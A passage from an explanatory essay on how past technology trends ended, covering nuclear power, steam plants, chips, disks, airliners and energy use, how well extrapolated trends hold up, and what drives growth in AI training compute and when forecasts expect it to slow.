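| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 52 |
| 1967 | 1980 | about 150 | 52 |
| Early 1970s | 2000 | about 1,000 | 98 |

The 1962 forecast for 1980 was too low. Later forecasts assumed that a rush of orders would continue. Utilities ordered about 87 gigawatts of reactors in the 1960s, averaging 850 megawatts each, compared with under 150 for those ordered in the 1950s. From 1971 to 1974 they ordered another 131 reactors averaging 1,100 megawatts. They cancelled 63 between 1975 and 1980 and ordered none after 1978.

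High costs and weak demand had already driven buyers away from nuclear plants, and orders had stopped, before the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Duke University says the accident effectively halted nuclear construction in the 1980s, but it probably made the remaining plants slower and more expensive to finish, and it may have ruled out an early recovery.

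Building a reactor cost about $150 per kilowatt of capacity in 1971, more than $600 after 1976 and more than $1,200 in the early 1980s. General prices rose about 2.5-fold over the same period, so the real cost roughly tripled. Researchers disagree about how much of the increase to blame on regulation, reactor size, and builders' failure to learn from one project to the next.

Reactors took longer to build as technical and regulatory requirements grew, and each extra year exposed a project to more inflation in wages and material prices. High interest rates also made construction loans more expensive.

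Utilities also had little experience with large reactors. The reactors they ordered in the 1960s were, on average, more than five times as large as those of the 1950s, and nobody had yet shown that units of that size were efficient. Nuclear power supplied only about 1 percent of American electricity in 1970, so utilities ordered the 1,100-megawatt units before they had learned much from the 850-megawatt ones.

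Regulation is hard to separate from the other causes, because the requirements grew in the same years as the reactors did, and both could lengthen a project. Coal plants also ran into trouble after manufacturers scaled them up too fast, and this began before strict environmental rules. So reactors would probably have disappointed their buyers to some extent under any regulator, though perhaps not by a factor of three.

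### Solar panels

Solar panels also have a known efficiency limit, but they have still become cheaper. In an ordinary cell, light with too little energy passes through, and any energy beyond what the cell can use becomes heat. These losses limit a silicon cell's efficiency to about 29 percent. Panels sold in the 1970s converted less than 10 percent of sunlight into electricity, and good ones now convert 22 to 24 percent.

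Better efficiency alone would have cut the price per watt by only a factor of two or three. The price has fallen much further because panels follow an experience curve. As total output repeatedly doubled, manufacturers found cheaper silicon, cut it into thinner slices and built much larger factories.

Steam power has less room than solar power to get cheaper. The owner of a steam plant has to buy fuel for as long as it runs, so a ceiling on efficiency limits how far the cost of its power can fall. Builders also put up large steam plants one at a time on site, while panel factories turn out millions of identical units and can correct a mistake within months. Costs that fall more slowly, including land, wiring and labour, now make up most of the price of a solar farm, so improvements in the panels will matter less and less to the price of its electricity.

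### How far growth in energy use could go

The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, asks how long energy use could keep growing under any technology. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Murphy adds human energy use to the sunlight that Earth absorbs and solves for the surface temperature:

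T = ((S + p0 × e^(rt)) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

S is the absorbed sunlight, about 960 watts for each square metre of Earth's cross-section. Human energy use in 2000, p0, was about 0.1 watts on the same basis. Its growth rate is r, t is the number of years since 2000, and σ is a constant of nature. The added 33 degrees account for the greenhouse effect.

At 2.3 percent a year, energy use grows tenfold every century. Waste heat would equal the sunlight Earth absorbs after about 400 years, and the oceans would reach boiling point a few decades later. Switching to solar power avoids much of the extra heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But with continued growth, people would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth after just over 400 years. Murphy argues that the calculation proves the trend must end, and expects it to end much sooner, perhaps within decades.

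Murphy's further claim, that economic growth must stop soon after energy growth does, is more open to dispute. He argues that if the economy grew tenfold every century while energy and food stayed scarce, they would have to become almost free, and nobody would sell scarce necessities that cheaply. Yet the American economy has grown for half a century since 1973 while energy use per person has fallen. Some of that fall came from moving factories abroad, and equipment cannot keep getting more efficient forever. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of their limit.

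In *Turning point* (2006), the economist and physicist Robert Ayres expected economic growth to end far sooner. He thought past growth came mainly from people turning fuel into useful work more efficiently. More efficient machines made goods cheaper, buyers wanted more of them, and larger factories then cut costs again. He found that the greatest American efficiency gains came before 1970, especially in power plants, and blamed the slowdown on a shortage of easy improvements, rigid institutions and regulation that protected monopolies. He concluded that American growth was "almost certainly decelerating and could soon cease altogether." Growth did slow, but the economy has grown by more than 40 percent since he wrote, with almost no increase in energy use. The efficiency slowdown he described was real, but he probably tied economic growth to it too closely.

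### Which limits were close in 1970?

Steam plants were close to their efficiency limit. Going from 33 to 48 percent is only about half a doubling, which would have taken seven or eight years at the early twentieth-century pace. Energy use was about 15 doublings short of Murphy's boiling point, or some 450 years away at 2.3 percent growth, so waste heat had nothing to do with the slowdown in the 1970s.

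Some plants reached 40 percent efficiency, so physics did not set the average at 33 percent. But each further gain needed more expensive steel and brought more breakdowns, so its cost rose steeply. Gordon's index of equipment prices fell rapidly relative to the official index until the late 1960s, then rose much faster than it. Buyers had strong reason to want efficient plants once fuel became expensive, which rules out demand saturation as the main cause. The trend therefore ended for both physical and economic reasons. The physical limit applied only to steam, much as the light-scattering limit applied only to solid glass. Modern gas plants burn fuel in a turbine at well over 1,000 °C and use the exhaust to make steam, and the best of them exceed 60 percent efficiency.

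Growth in electricity use slowed mostly for economic reasons. Physical limits did not prevent Americans from using more, since Icelanders use about four times as much per person, largely in aluminium smelters. Americans bought less than the utilities expected because the price rose and demand saturated, with nearly every home already connected. The oil crisis, the move from manufacturing to services, and efficiency standards for cars and appliances did more to slow total energy use than any change inside power plants.

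Physics did not stop American nuclear growth either, since reactors kept working at the sizes utilities had ordered and other countries went on building them. The real cost of nuclear power tripled just as the need for new plants disappeared. Safety rules also limited growth, though by how much is disputed, but utilities with a fifth more capacity than they needed would probably have cancelled many of their orders anyway.

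## Taken together, which kind of limit ended the past trends?

Five of the six trends in the table had a mixed ending, and only American energy use stopped growing fast mainly for economic reasons. The three columns before the verdict show the results of the three tests. A "commercial" trend follows what ordinary customers bought or used, rather than the best anyone achieved.

| Trend | Type | Where it stopped | Nearest physical limit | Did anyone exceed it? | Cost of the next step | Did buyers want it at that price? | Verdict |
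|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Commercial | 3.6 GHz, 2004 | No fixed ceiling, but leakage stopped voltages from falling | Yes, 6 GHz at the time and 9.2 GHz by 2026 | 11% more speed for about 37% more heat | Very few did, because two slower cores were better value | Mixed |
| Cost per transistor | Price-performance | 28 nm, about 2012 | Light too coarse to print finer patterns in one pass | Yes, 3 nm chips are on sale | Processing cost rose 29% at 14 nm, after about 15% at earlier nodes | Phone makers did, some chip designers did not | Mixed |
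| Disk density | Commercial | 635 gigabits per square inch, 2010 | About 1,400 without heating the disk | Yes, in the laboratory | Probably jumped, but makers publish no figures | Data centers did if it was cheap, laptop owners did not | Mixed, physics first |
| Airliner speed | Commercial | 600 mph, 1958 | Drag rises steeply near 660 mph | Yes, Concorde flew at 1,350 mph | 3.3 times the price of a 747 for the same carrying capacity | Too few passengers did | Mixed, then a policy limit |
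| Steam-plant efficiency | Commercial | 32%, about 1960 | About 48% | Yes, the best plants reached 40% | At most 4% less fuel for fifty times the corrosion | Utilities wanted the savings but not the breakdowns | Mixed |
| American energy use | Consumption | About 12 kilowatts per person, 1973 | Waste heat, some 15 doublings away | Yes, Icelanders use four times as much electricity each | Fuel prices rose | No, and demand was partly saturated | Economic |

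In the mixed cases, the physical obstacle was usually close. Disk density had 1.1 doublings left before the limit for unheated recording, and steam plants had 0.6 of a doubling left. Processors and airliners have no such clear limit, but the fastest processor ever measured is 1.4 doublings above the 2004 level, and Concorde flew 1.2 doublings faster than the 707, at about the highest speed that ordinary aluminium can survive. At the old rates of growth, these gains would have taken two or three years for disks and processors, eight for steam plants and sixteen for airliners. An unlimited budget could therefore have extended these trends by roughly one doubling, unless a new technology moved the limit.

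Trends in record performance did not reliably outlast trends in commercial products. The air speed record kept doubling for seven years after airliners stopped getting faster, because air forces were paying for it. But the clock speed record slowed at the same time as ordinary processors, and the record energy of particle colliders stalled when governments stopped paying for much bigger machines.

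Rival technologies often took over part of the job, but none of them restored the old pace. Multi-core chips kept computers improving, but at 17 percent a year instead of 58. Flash replaced disks in laptops but was too expensive for bulk storage. Gas plants passed the efficiency ceiling for steam, but the rise from 40 percent to just over 60 was little more than half a doubling and took decades. Airline passengers got nothing faster, and nobody found a cheaper replacement for the silicon transistor.

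### Was physics behind all of them?

One could argue that calling the limits "mixed" overstates the role of economics. Buyers refused the next step because it was expensive, and it was expensive because of leaking electrons, shock waves or corroding steel. Customers did not suddenly become poorer or less interested in 1958 or 2004. Even if they had paid, they would have got only about one more doubling.

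Research on rates of improvement gives this view some support. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites a comparison by the engineer Christopher Magee and colleagues, who found that performance improved by 3.1 to 65 percent a year, depending on the technology, and that each technology's rate stayed roughly constant. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) offers an explanation based on a simulation of inventors who combine existing ideas into new designs. It concluded that the pace of improvement depends at least partly, and possibly largely, on how a technology's components interact and how its performance scales with its dimensions, and less on investment in research.

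A physical obstacle in one component can also hold up the rest of a technology. Farmer, Redner and Trancik (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of connected components. When some components have many more connections than others, a few of them can become bottlenecks, and the number of bottlenecks determines whether progress is steady or alternates between long standstills and occasional large jumps. Supply voltage was this kind of bottleneck in processors.

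The price of coal, rather than a law of nature, limits how cheap coal power can get. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that coal cost about as much as in 1890, after inflation, and made up roughly 40 percent of the cost of coal-fired electricity. So even if the plants cost nothing, the electricity could get only 60 percent cheaper unless they burned less coal per unit of electricity.

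Physical limits explain well how large the obstacles were, but not when the trends ended. Leakage, drag and corrosion followed the same laws while the trends continued, and buyers paid for many steps that cost more than the last. How far a trend went also depended on who was buying, even though the laws of nature were the same for every buyer. Governments paid for Concorde, phone makers for chips beyond 28 nm and data centers for heat-assisted drives, when other customers would not.

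The history of chips also makes it hard to believe that research spending matters little. Companies kept raising their research effort just to hold the growth in density steady, and they wasted most of that money if effort hardly mattered. Physics does not explain the slowdown in energy use, because the nearest physical limit was centuries away. In the other five cases, physics mostly explains why the next step cost so much, while buyers' decisions explain why the trend stopped there instead of a doubling later.

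### Would other measures or other cases change the verdicts?

Some of the verdicts depend on the choice of measure. Transistors per chip kept growing after 2012 and airliner fuel use per seat kept falling after 1958, so by those measures neither trend ended then. Disk density nearly stalled after 2010, but the price per terabyte kept falling, though more slowly than before. Electricity prices rose after 1973 largely because coal prices did, so the ending looks more economic when measured by electricity prices than by plant efficiency.

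In general, a law of nature can directly limit a trend measured in gigahertz or bits per square inch. No law of nature sets a price, so the limit on a trend measured in dollars will always look at least partly economic. The choice of growth rate also matters, because different growth measures imply different ideas of speed and acceleration (Tankwa, 2026). In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa recommends treating S-curves as regularities in the data instead of causes or universal laws.

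A bigger problem is that these six trends are famous because they ended, so they can show how trends end but not how often. They probably also overstate the role of physics, because trends that stop when people have enough of something get less attention. Demand saturation may well be more common than the table implies. The six cases aren't independent either, since clock speed and transistor cost depend on the same factories.

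### How well do extrapolated trends hold up?

Estimating how often trends break requires a large set of technologies that weren't chosen because they had stalled. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures. This gave them 62 series of 10 to 39 years, mostly for chemicals, energy and computer hardware. They tested the forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data from before some past date and comparing it with what happened next.

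Forecasts got worse slowly as they extended further ahead. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 0.025 with each extra year. With data up to 2009, the forecast for household solar electricity was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents), and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents). The choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of forecasting rule. Beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

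Farmer and Lafond used 53 technologies from a very similar database and wrote the trend as a random walk with a steady drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change per year, and n is a random shock of typical size K. Shocks do not cancel out, so an expensive year raises the whole path after it. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is

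K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the slope. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30 with five years of past changes, and about 10 + 3 = 13 with 33 years. More history mainly helps to estimate the slope.

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts, each made from six years of cost data and extending up to 20 years ahead. The simple formula understated the squared errors by about half, because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. After they corrected for this, the formula matched the errors at nearly every forecast length.

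The corrected formula gives the chance that a cost falls less than half as fast over the next ten years as it did before. The table below shows this chance for five of their technologies.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Chance of less than half that pace over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | about 2% |
| Hard drives | 44% | about 4% |
| Memory chips | 36% | about 11% |
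| Solar panels | 10% | about 25% |
| Aluminium | 2% | about 40% |

Aluminium's figure is high because its yearly price swings are large compared with the price's slow decline. Over a single decade, a chance run of bad years looks just like a break in the trend.

For transistors and hard drives, the formula probably underestimated the chance of a slowdown. The price of disk space fell 15 percent a year from 2010 to 2020, and the formula gives about a 1 percent chance of a decade that slow. Among 53 technologies, one such surprise every twenty years or so would be normal. But if the cost of a transistor has not fallen since 2012, as Milind Shah of Google has argued, the chance of that under the formula is less than one in ten thousand. The formula assumes a random walk, which has no built-in limit, so it cannot account for a trend that is reaching one.

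The database also leaves out some of the places where a break is most likely. Most of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they stop just before the oil shock raised the price of the raw materials for many of those chemicals. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs showed no clear decline, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had been rising by about 14 percent a year. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but found that breaks were neither large nor common enough to spoil the forecasts overall. Further ahead, actual progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and there is little data beyond that.

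Lafond and colleagues later ran a similar test on 51 technologies and got much the same result. Wright's law did only slightly better than a plain time trend, even though the test gave it the true future output. They caution that their data come from published experience curves and are not a representative sample. Technologies in these databases rarely have a large drop in annual production, which matters for trends that end because of demand.

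A trend can also break by speeding up. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of energy costs against actual 2019 costs. Statistical models did better than experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses* found that costs began to fall faster in five of eight energy-related technologies, and that public investment or deployment programmes often accompanied the change. However, all eight had a known history of such programmes, so they are also a selected group.

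The newest test measures how widely people use a technology instead of what it costs. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead, with a technology at 5 percent of its final level. Standard methods do worse. Wagenvoort's thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), shows that they tend to put the ceiling too low, even when 30 percent of the curve is visible. But the database leaves out technologies that failed early, such as supersonic airliners, so the factor of two applies to technologies that succeeded.

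### The chance of a break in a given decade

*All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that every exponential ends because some resource runs out. That is almost certainly true, but a trend that is bound to end someday can still be unlikely to end in the next ten years.

The six famous cases give a rough upper estimate of the chance that a trend ends in a given decade. The trends ran for about 25 decades in total, counting from 1981 for clock speed, 1965 for transistor cost, 1956 for disk density, 1936 for airliners, 1882 for power plants and 1950 for energy use. Six endings in 25 decades is 24 percent per decade. This overstates the risk because the count leaves out trends that are still running, and several of the six started before those dates.

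If we know nothing about a technology, it seems reasonable to put the chance that its steady trend slows by more than half at between 10% and 25% per decade. This range is more a judgement than a measurement, and the figures for individual technologies vary more widely.

Knowing the technology should change the estimate a good deal. The essay recommends working out which input is running out and how fast. For disks and steam plants, someone who did this in time could have found a physical limit about one doubling away or less. But a nearby obstacle doesn't prove that a trend will end, and chipmakers got past several obstacles they had expected to stop them.

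## What drives the growth of AI computing, and when do forecasts say it will slow?

Since 2020, companies have increased the amount of calculation, or compute, used to train their largest AI models about fivefold every year. Training means adjusting a model on large amounts of data before anyone uses it. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The largest known training run, for the chatbot Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. By comparison, genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year at its fastest, and mobile phone use twofold. Past trends are therefore a poor guide to how long this one can last, so it makes more sense to ask which of its inputs will run out.

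### Where the growth comes from

The simplest way to split the growth is by money:

training compute = spending on the run × compute per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 1.49× a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2× annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly. Spending doubles about 1.8 times a year and compute per dollar about 0.6 times, so about three of every four doublings in training compute come from bigger budgets.

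In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) used US investment statistics to reconstruct the total stock of computing equipment, and found that it grew almost entirely because prices fell. AI computing could grow faster because it started small and drew in money from elsewhere. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022.

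The same growth can also be split by physical inputs:

training compute = electrical power × compute per unit of energy × length of the run

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, found that the power drawn by the largest training runs had grown 2.1× a year. The energy they used had grown about 3× a year, so the runs must have become about 1.4× longer each year. Chips became 1.28× more energy-efficient a year between 2010 and 2024. Together, the increases in power, run length and efficiency multiply computing by about 3.8× a year. Part of the remaining growth comes from less precise arithmetic, because a chip can process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones.

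| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
| Cost of a training run | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Compute per dollar of AI chips sold, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Power drawn by a training run | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Compute per unit of energy, 2010–2024 | 1.28× | 2.8 years |
| Length of notable training runs, since 2010 | 1.2× | 3.8 years |
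| Total computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |

Some of these rates are uncertain. AI companies disclose little about their newest models, so Epoch AI has limited data on training compute after early 2025. Compute per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that the average gain was 36 to 66 percent a year. Prices also depend on Nvidia's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much compute per dollar as the average purchase in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

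AI supercomputers use more power mostly because they contain more chips, so much of their physical growth also depends on spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest now contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

Lengthening a training run costs less than buying more chips, but runs cannot keep getting longer. If a run takes too long, a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly trained for about 100 days, and by 2025 runs seemed to have settled at around two months. If run length has stopped growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

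Companies could also give training a larger share of their compute. Epoch AI estimates that 60 to 80 percent has gone to inference, which means running finished models for users. Training and inference stay fairly balanced because, on the evidence so far, a company can use about ten times more compute for training and about ten times less for inference and get the same quality. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it. If it used 10 units for each, it would get equally good answers with a total of 20 units instead of 101. But this source of growth is small, because raising the training share from 30 to 60 percent adds only one doubling of training compute, which takes five months at the current pace.

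### How long can spending keep tripling?

If compute grows 4× a year while compute per dollar grows 1.3× a year, the long-run rate in the 2025 report, spending has to grow about 3.1× a year. In 2026 companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, almost 1 percent of world output. If spending tripled every year, it would reach $3 trillion in 2027, $9 trillion in 2028 and $27 trillion in 2029, nearly a quarter of today's world output. Another tripling in 2030 would bring it to about 70 percent. If compute per dollar grew 1.49× a year instead, spending would reach that share only about half a year later.

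Actual spending has grown more slowly. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure, mostly on chips and data centers, by about 70 percent a year. Compute per dollar improves 1.49× a year, so the compute they can buy grows about 2.5× a year, which matches the growth in chip sales. Even at that rate, AI spending would reach a tenth of today's world output by about 2031.

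AI compute would still grow if spending stopped growing, because old chips keep working and each dollar buys more compute every year. Suppose the world's AI compute has just tripled in a year from 0.5 to 1.5 units, an addition of 1 unit. If spending then stays flat and nobody retires any chips, the next three years' purchases add 1.5, 2.2 and 3.3 units. The total grows 2×, 1.7× and 1.6×, and its growth settles toward 1.49× a year, the rate at which compute per dollar improves. Epoch AI earlier considered a case in which budgets grow only as fast as the economy. With 3 percent economic growth, compute would double every 20 months at the recent rate of price improvement, or every 28 months at the older rate of 1.3×.

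### The share the leading labs can still take

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. Those two, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab probably used less than half in total.

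In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs start with 20 percent of world compute in May 2026 and grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×. Their share then rises by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It reaches 27 percent in 2027, 47 percent in 2029 and 84 percent in 2031. It would pass 100 percent at the end of 2031, so the labs would have to slow down by then.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its findings, estimates that the world's AI compute grew 2.6× over the latest year. At that rate, if the two labs kept growing 4× a year, they would be using all of it around the start of 2030, earlier than previous growth figures implied. If all five labs grew 4× a year from their 45 percent share at the end of 2025, they would reach that limit in late 2028, even with the total growing 3× a year. In practice the labs should run short earlier, because Google and Meta need much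 of their compute for search, advertising and cloud customers, and other companies need chips too.

AI labs are already renting compute from one another. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 chips, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic more compute quickly but did not increase the world's supply.

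After that, a lab's compute could grow only about as fast as the whole industry's. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up 4× growth would mean more than doubling capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Whether AI will do so is the main uncertainty in the argument, since an economy in which AI did a large share of the work could afford far more chips. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop if growth in compute slows, because chips will keep improving and labs can train new models on the compute they have.

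### Earlier forecasts of an economic end

Several people had already predicted that money would limit the growth of AI computing. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about 11× a year. The most expensive experiment at the time, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million, and costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a large technology company might spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of the country's annual output, about the share it spent on the atomic bomb at the project's peak. Companies would reach their limit in 2022 or early 2023, and the government about a year later. Much cheaper specialised chips could add three or four years.

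The trend ended almost at once. A LessWrong post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, reported that the computing used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the trend would continue for five years. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, cost perhaps $5 to $12 million, roughly a two-thousandth of Carey's ceiling for companies. Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended while spending was still far below his ceiling.

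Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the old trend in training compute from 2021 and estimated its cost at Google's chip rental rates. On that trend, the largest model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than the whole US economy by June 2026. If computing had become cheaper twice as fast as they expected, this would have been delayed by less than a year. They expected the trend to break within two or three years and thought it might already have broken. By their figures, GPT-3 used about 3,600 units of compute when the trend implied 20,000. Grok 4, in 2025, used about as much compute as the old trend would have reached in autumn 2022.

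Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would come next. They expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scale, but training compute kept growing fivefold a year. By autumn 2026, Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also set a ceiling of 1 percent of national output on the cost of a single training run in a 2020 draft report. She assumed that a run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would double every two years, reaching the ceiling in the early 2040s. If it instead grew 3.5× a year from the same starting point, it would reach the ceiling in under five years. Her ceiling may still be right, but spending is approaching it much faster than she assumed.

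### Can training runs keep growing to 2030?

More recent studies have looked at supplies as well as budgets. In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4, which in turn used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, the 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page. The study estimated the largest run that each supply would allow in 2030:

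| Supply | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |

Power would probably run short first, then chips, while unavoidable delays inside the computation would matter only above 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The power estimate assumes that the best-supplied company gets a third of the electricity available to American AI data centers and uses 80 percent of it for one training run. The forecast does not predict whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

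Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1, a Meta model that trained on 27 megawatts for 72 days. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but its chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double their output, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six nuclear reactors. If runs stay at two months, the 2030 run would need about 20 gigawatts. That is within Epoch AI's range for several sites combined, but far more than it expected at any one site.

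The 2025 report expected 4–5× growth to continue until 2030, when training one of the largest models would take around 10^29 FLOP and require chips and data centers costing about $200 billion. The report found no clear technical barrier and called investment the largest uncertainty. As evidence that investment would continue, it cited orders for chips and data centers, which already supported the trend until 2028, and AI companies' revenue, which had been growing 2–3× a year. This evidence is reasonable for the next few years but weaker for 2030, because nobody had committed the money yet.

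In 2025, the world's installed AI compute was already growing more slowly than training runs, at 2.3× a year. A frontier run at full scale used about 2.5 percent of that compute, so runs had plenty of room to grow. But if they grow 4.5× a year, one run would need about an eighth of the world's total by early 2028, the same share OpenAI used for everything at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training can outgrow total compute only by taking a larger share of it, which has to stop at some point. The forecasts for 2030 are therefore consistent with a slowdown that begins between about 2028 and 2031.

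### Longer waits for each step

Epoch AI argued separately in 2025 that investors would rather not bet a trillion dollars at once on uncertain returns, so they expand in steps and look at the results of each before paying for the next. As the steps get larger, each one takes longer.

| Compute investment | What it requires | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
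| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the accumulating delays would push that to around 2035.

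Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. Investors might be able to use better tests to judge what a model is worth before it reaches customers, so they would not have to wait for the results of each step. Builders can also work faster, as xAI did when it built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Companies could apply for permits before they have funding, or governments could pay for a crash programme. Epoch AI thought the effect might be about half as large as its central estimate, but still expected a slowdown.

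The labs' spending shows little sign of a slowdown so far. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Labs also sign contracts years ahead, which suggests that they and their backers are less cautious than the argument assumes. Labs can avoid the wait by renting existing capacity, although that uses up the room discussed above. Growth across the industry may be slowing a little. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales has weakened since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* points to a financial strain, with the capital spending of five large technology companies on course to exceed their operating cash flow in late 2026.

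### What would slower growth do to AI abilities?

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) cautions that the measurements are less precise than many people assume, and that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own.

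Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A measures the quality of the algorithms, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. F is a function that has to be estimated from data. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, the constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and the constant β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

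If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Slower compute growth therefore also slows the algorithms. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that they are proportional:

growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth (measured in doublings per year) halves, the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

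Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off slightly at the top. They did not consider this evidence decisive. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. On that path, models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If they have to succeed 80 percent of the time, they reach it seven years later than the trend suggests.

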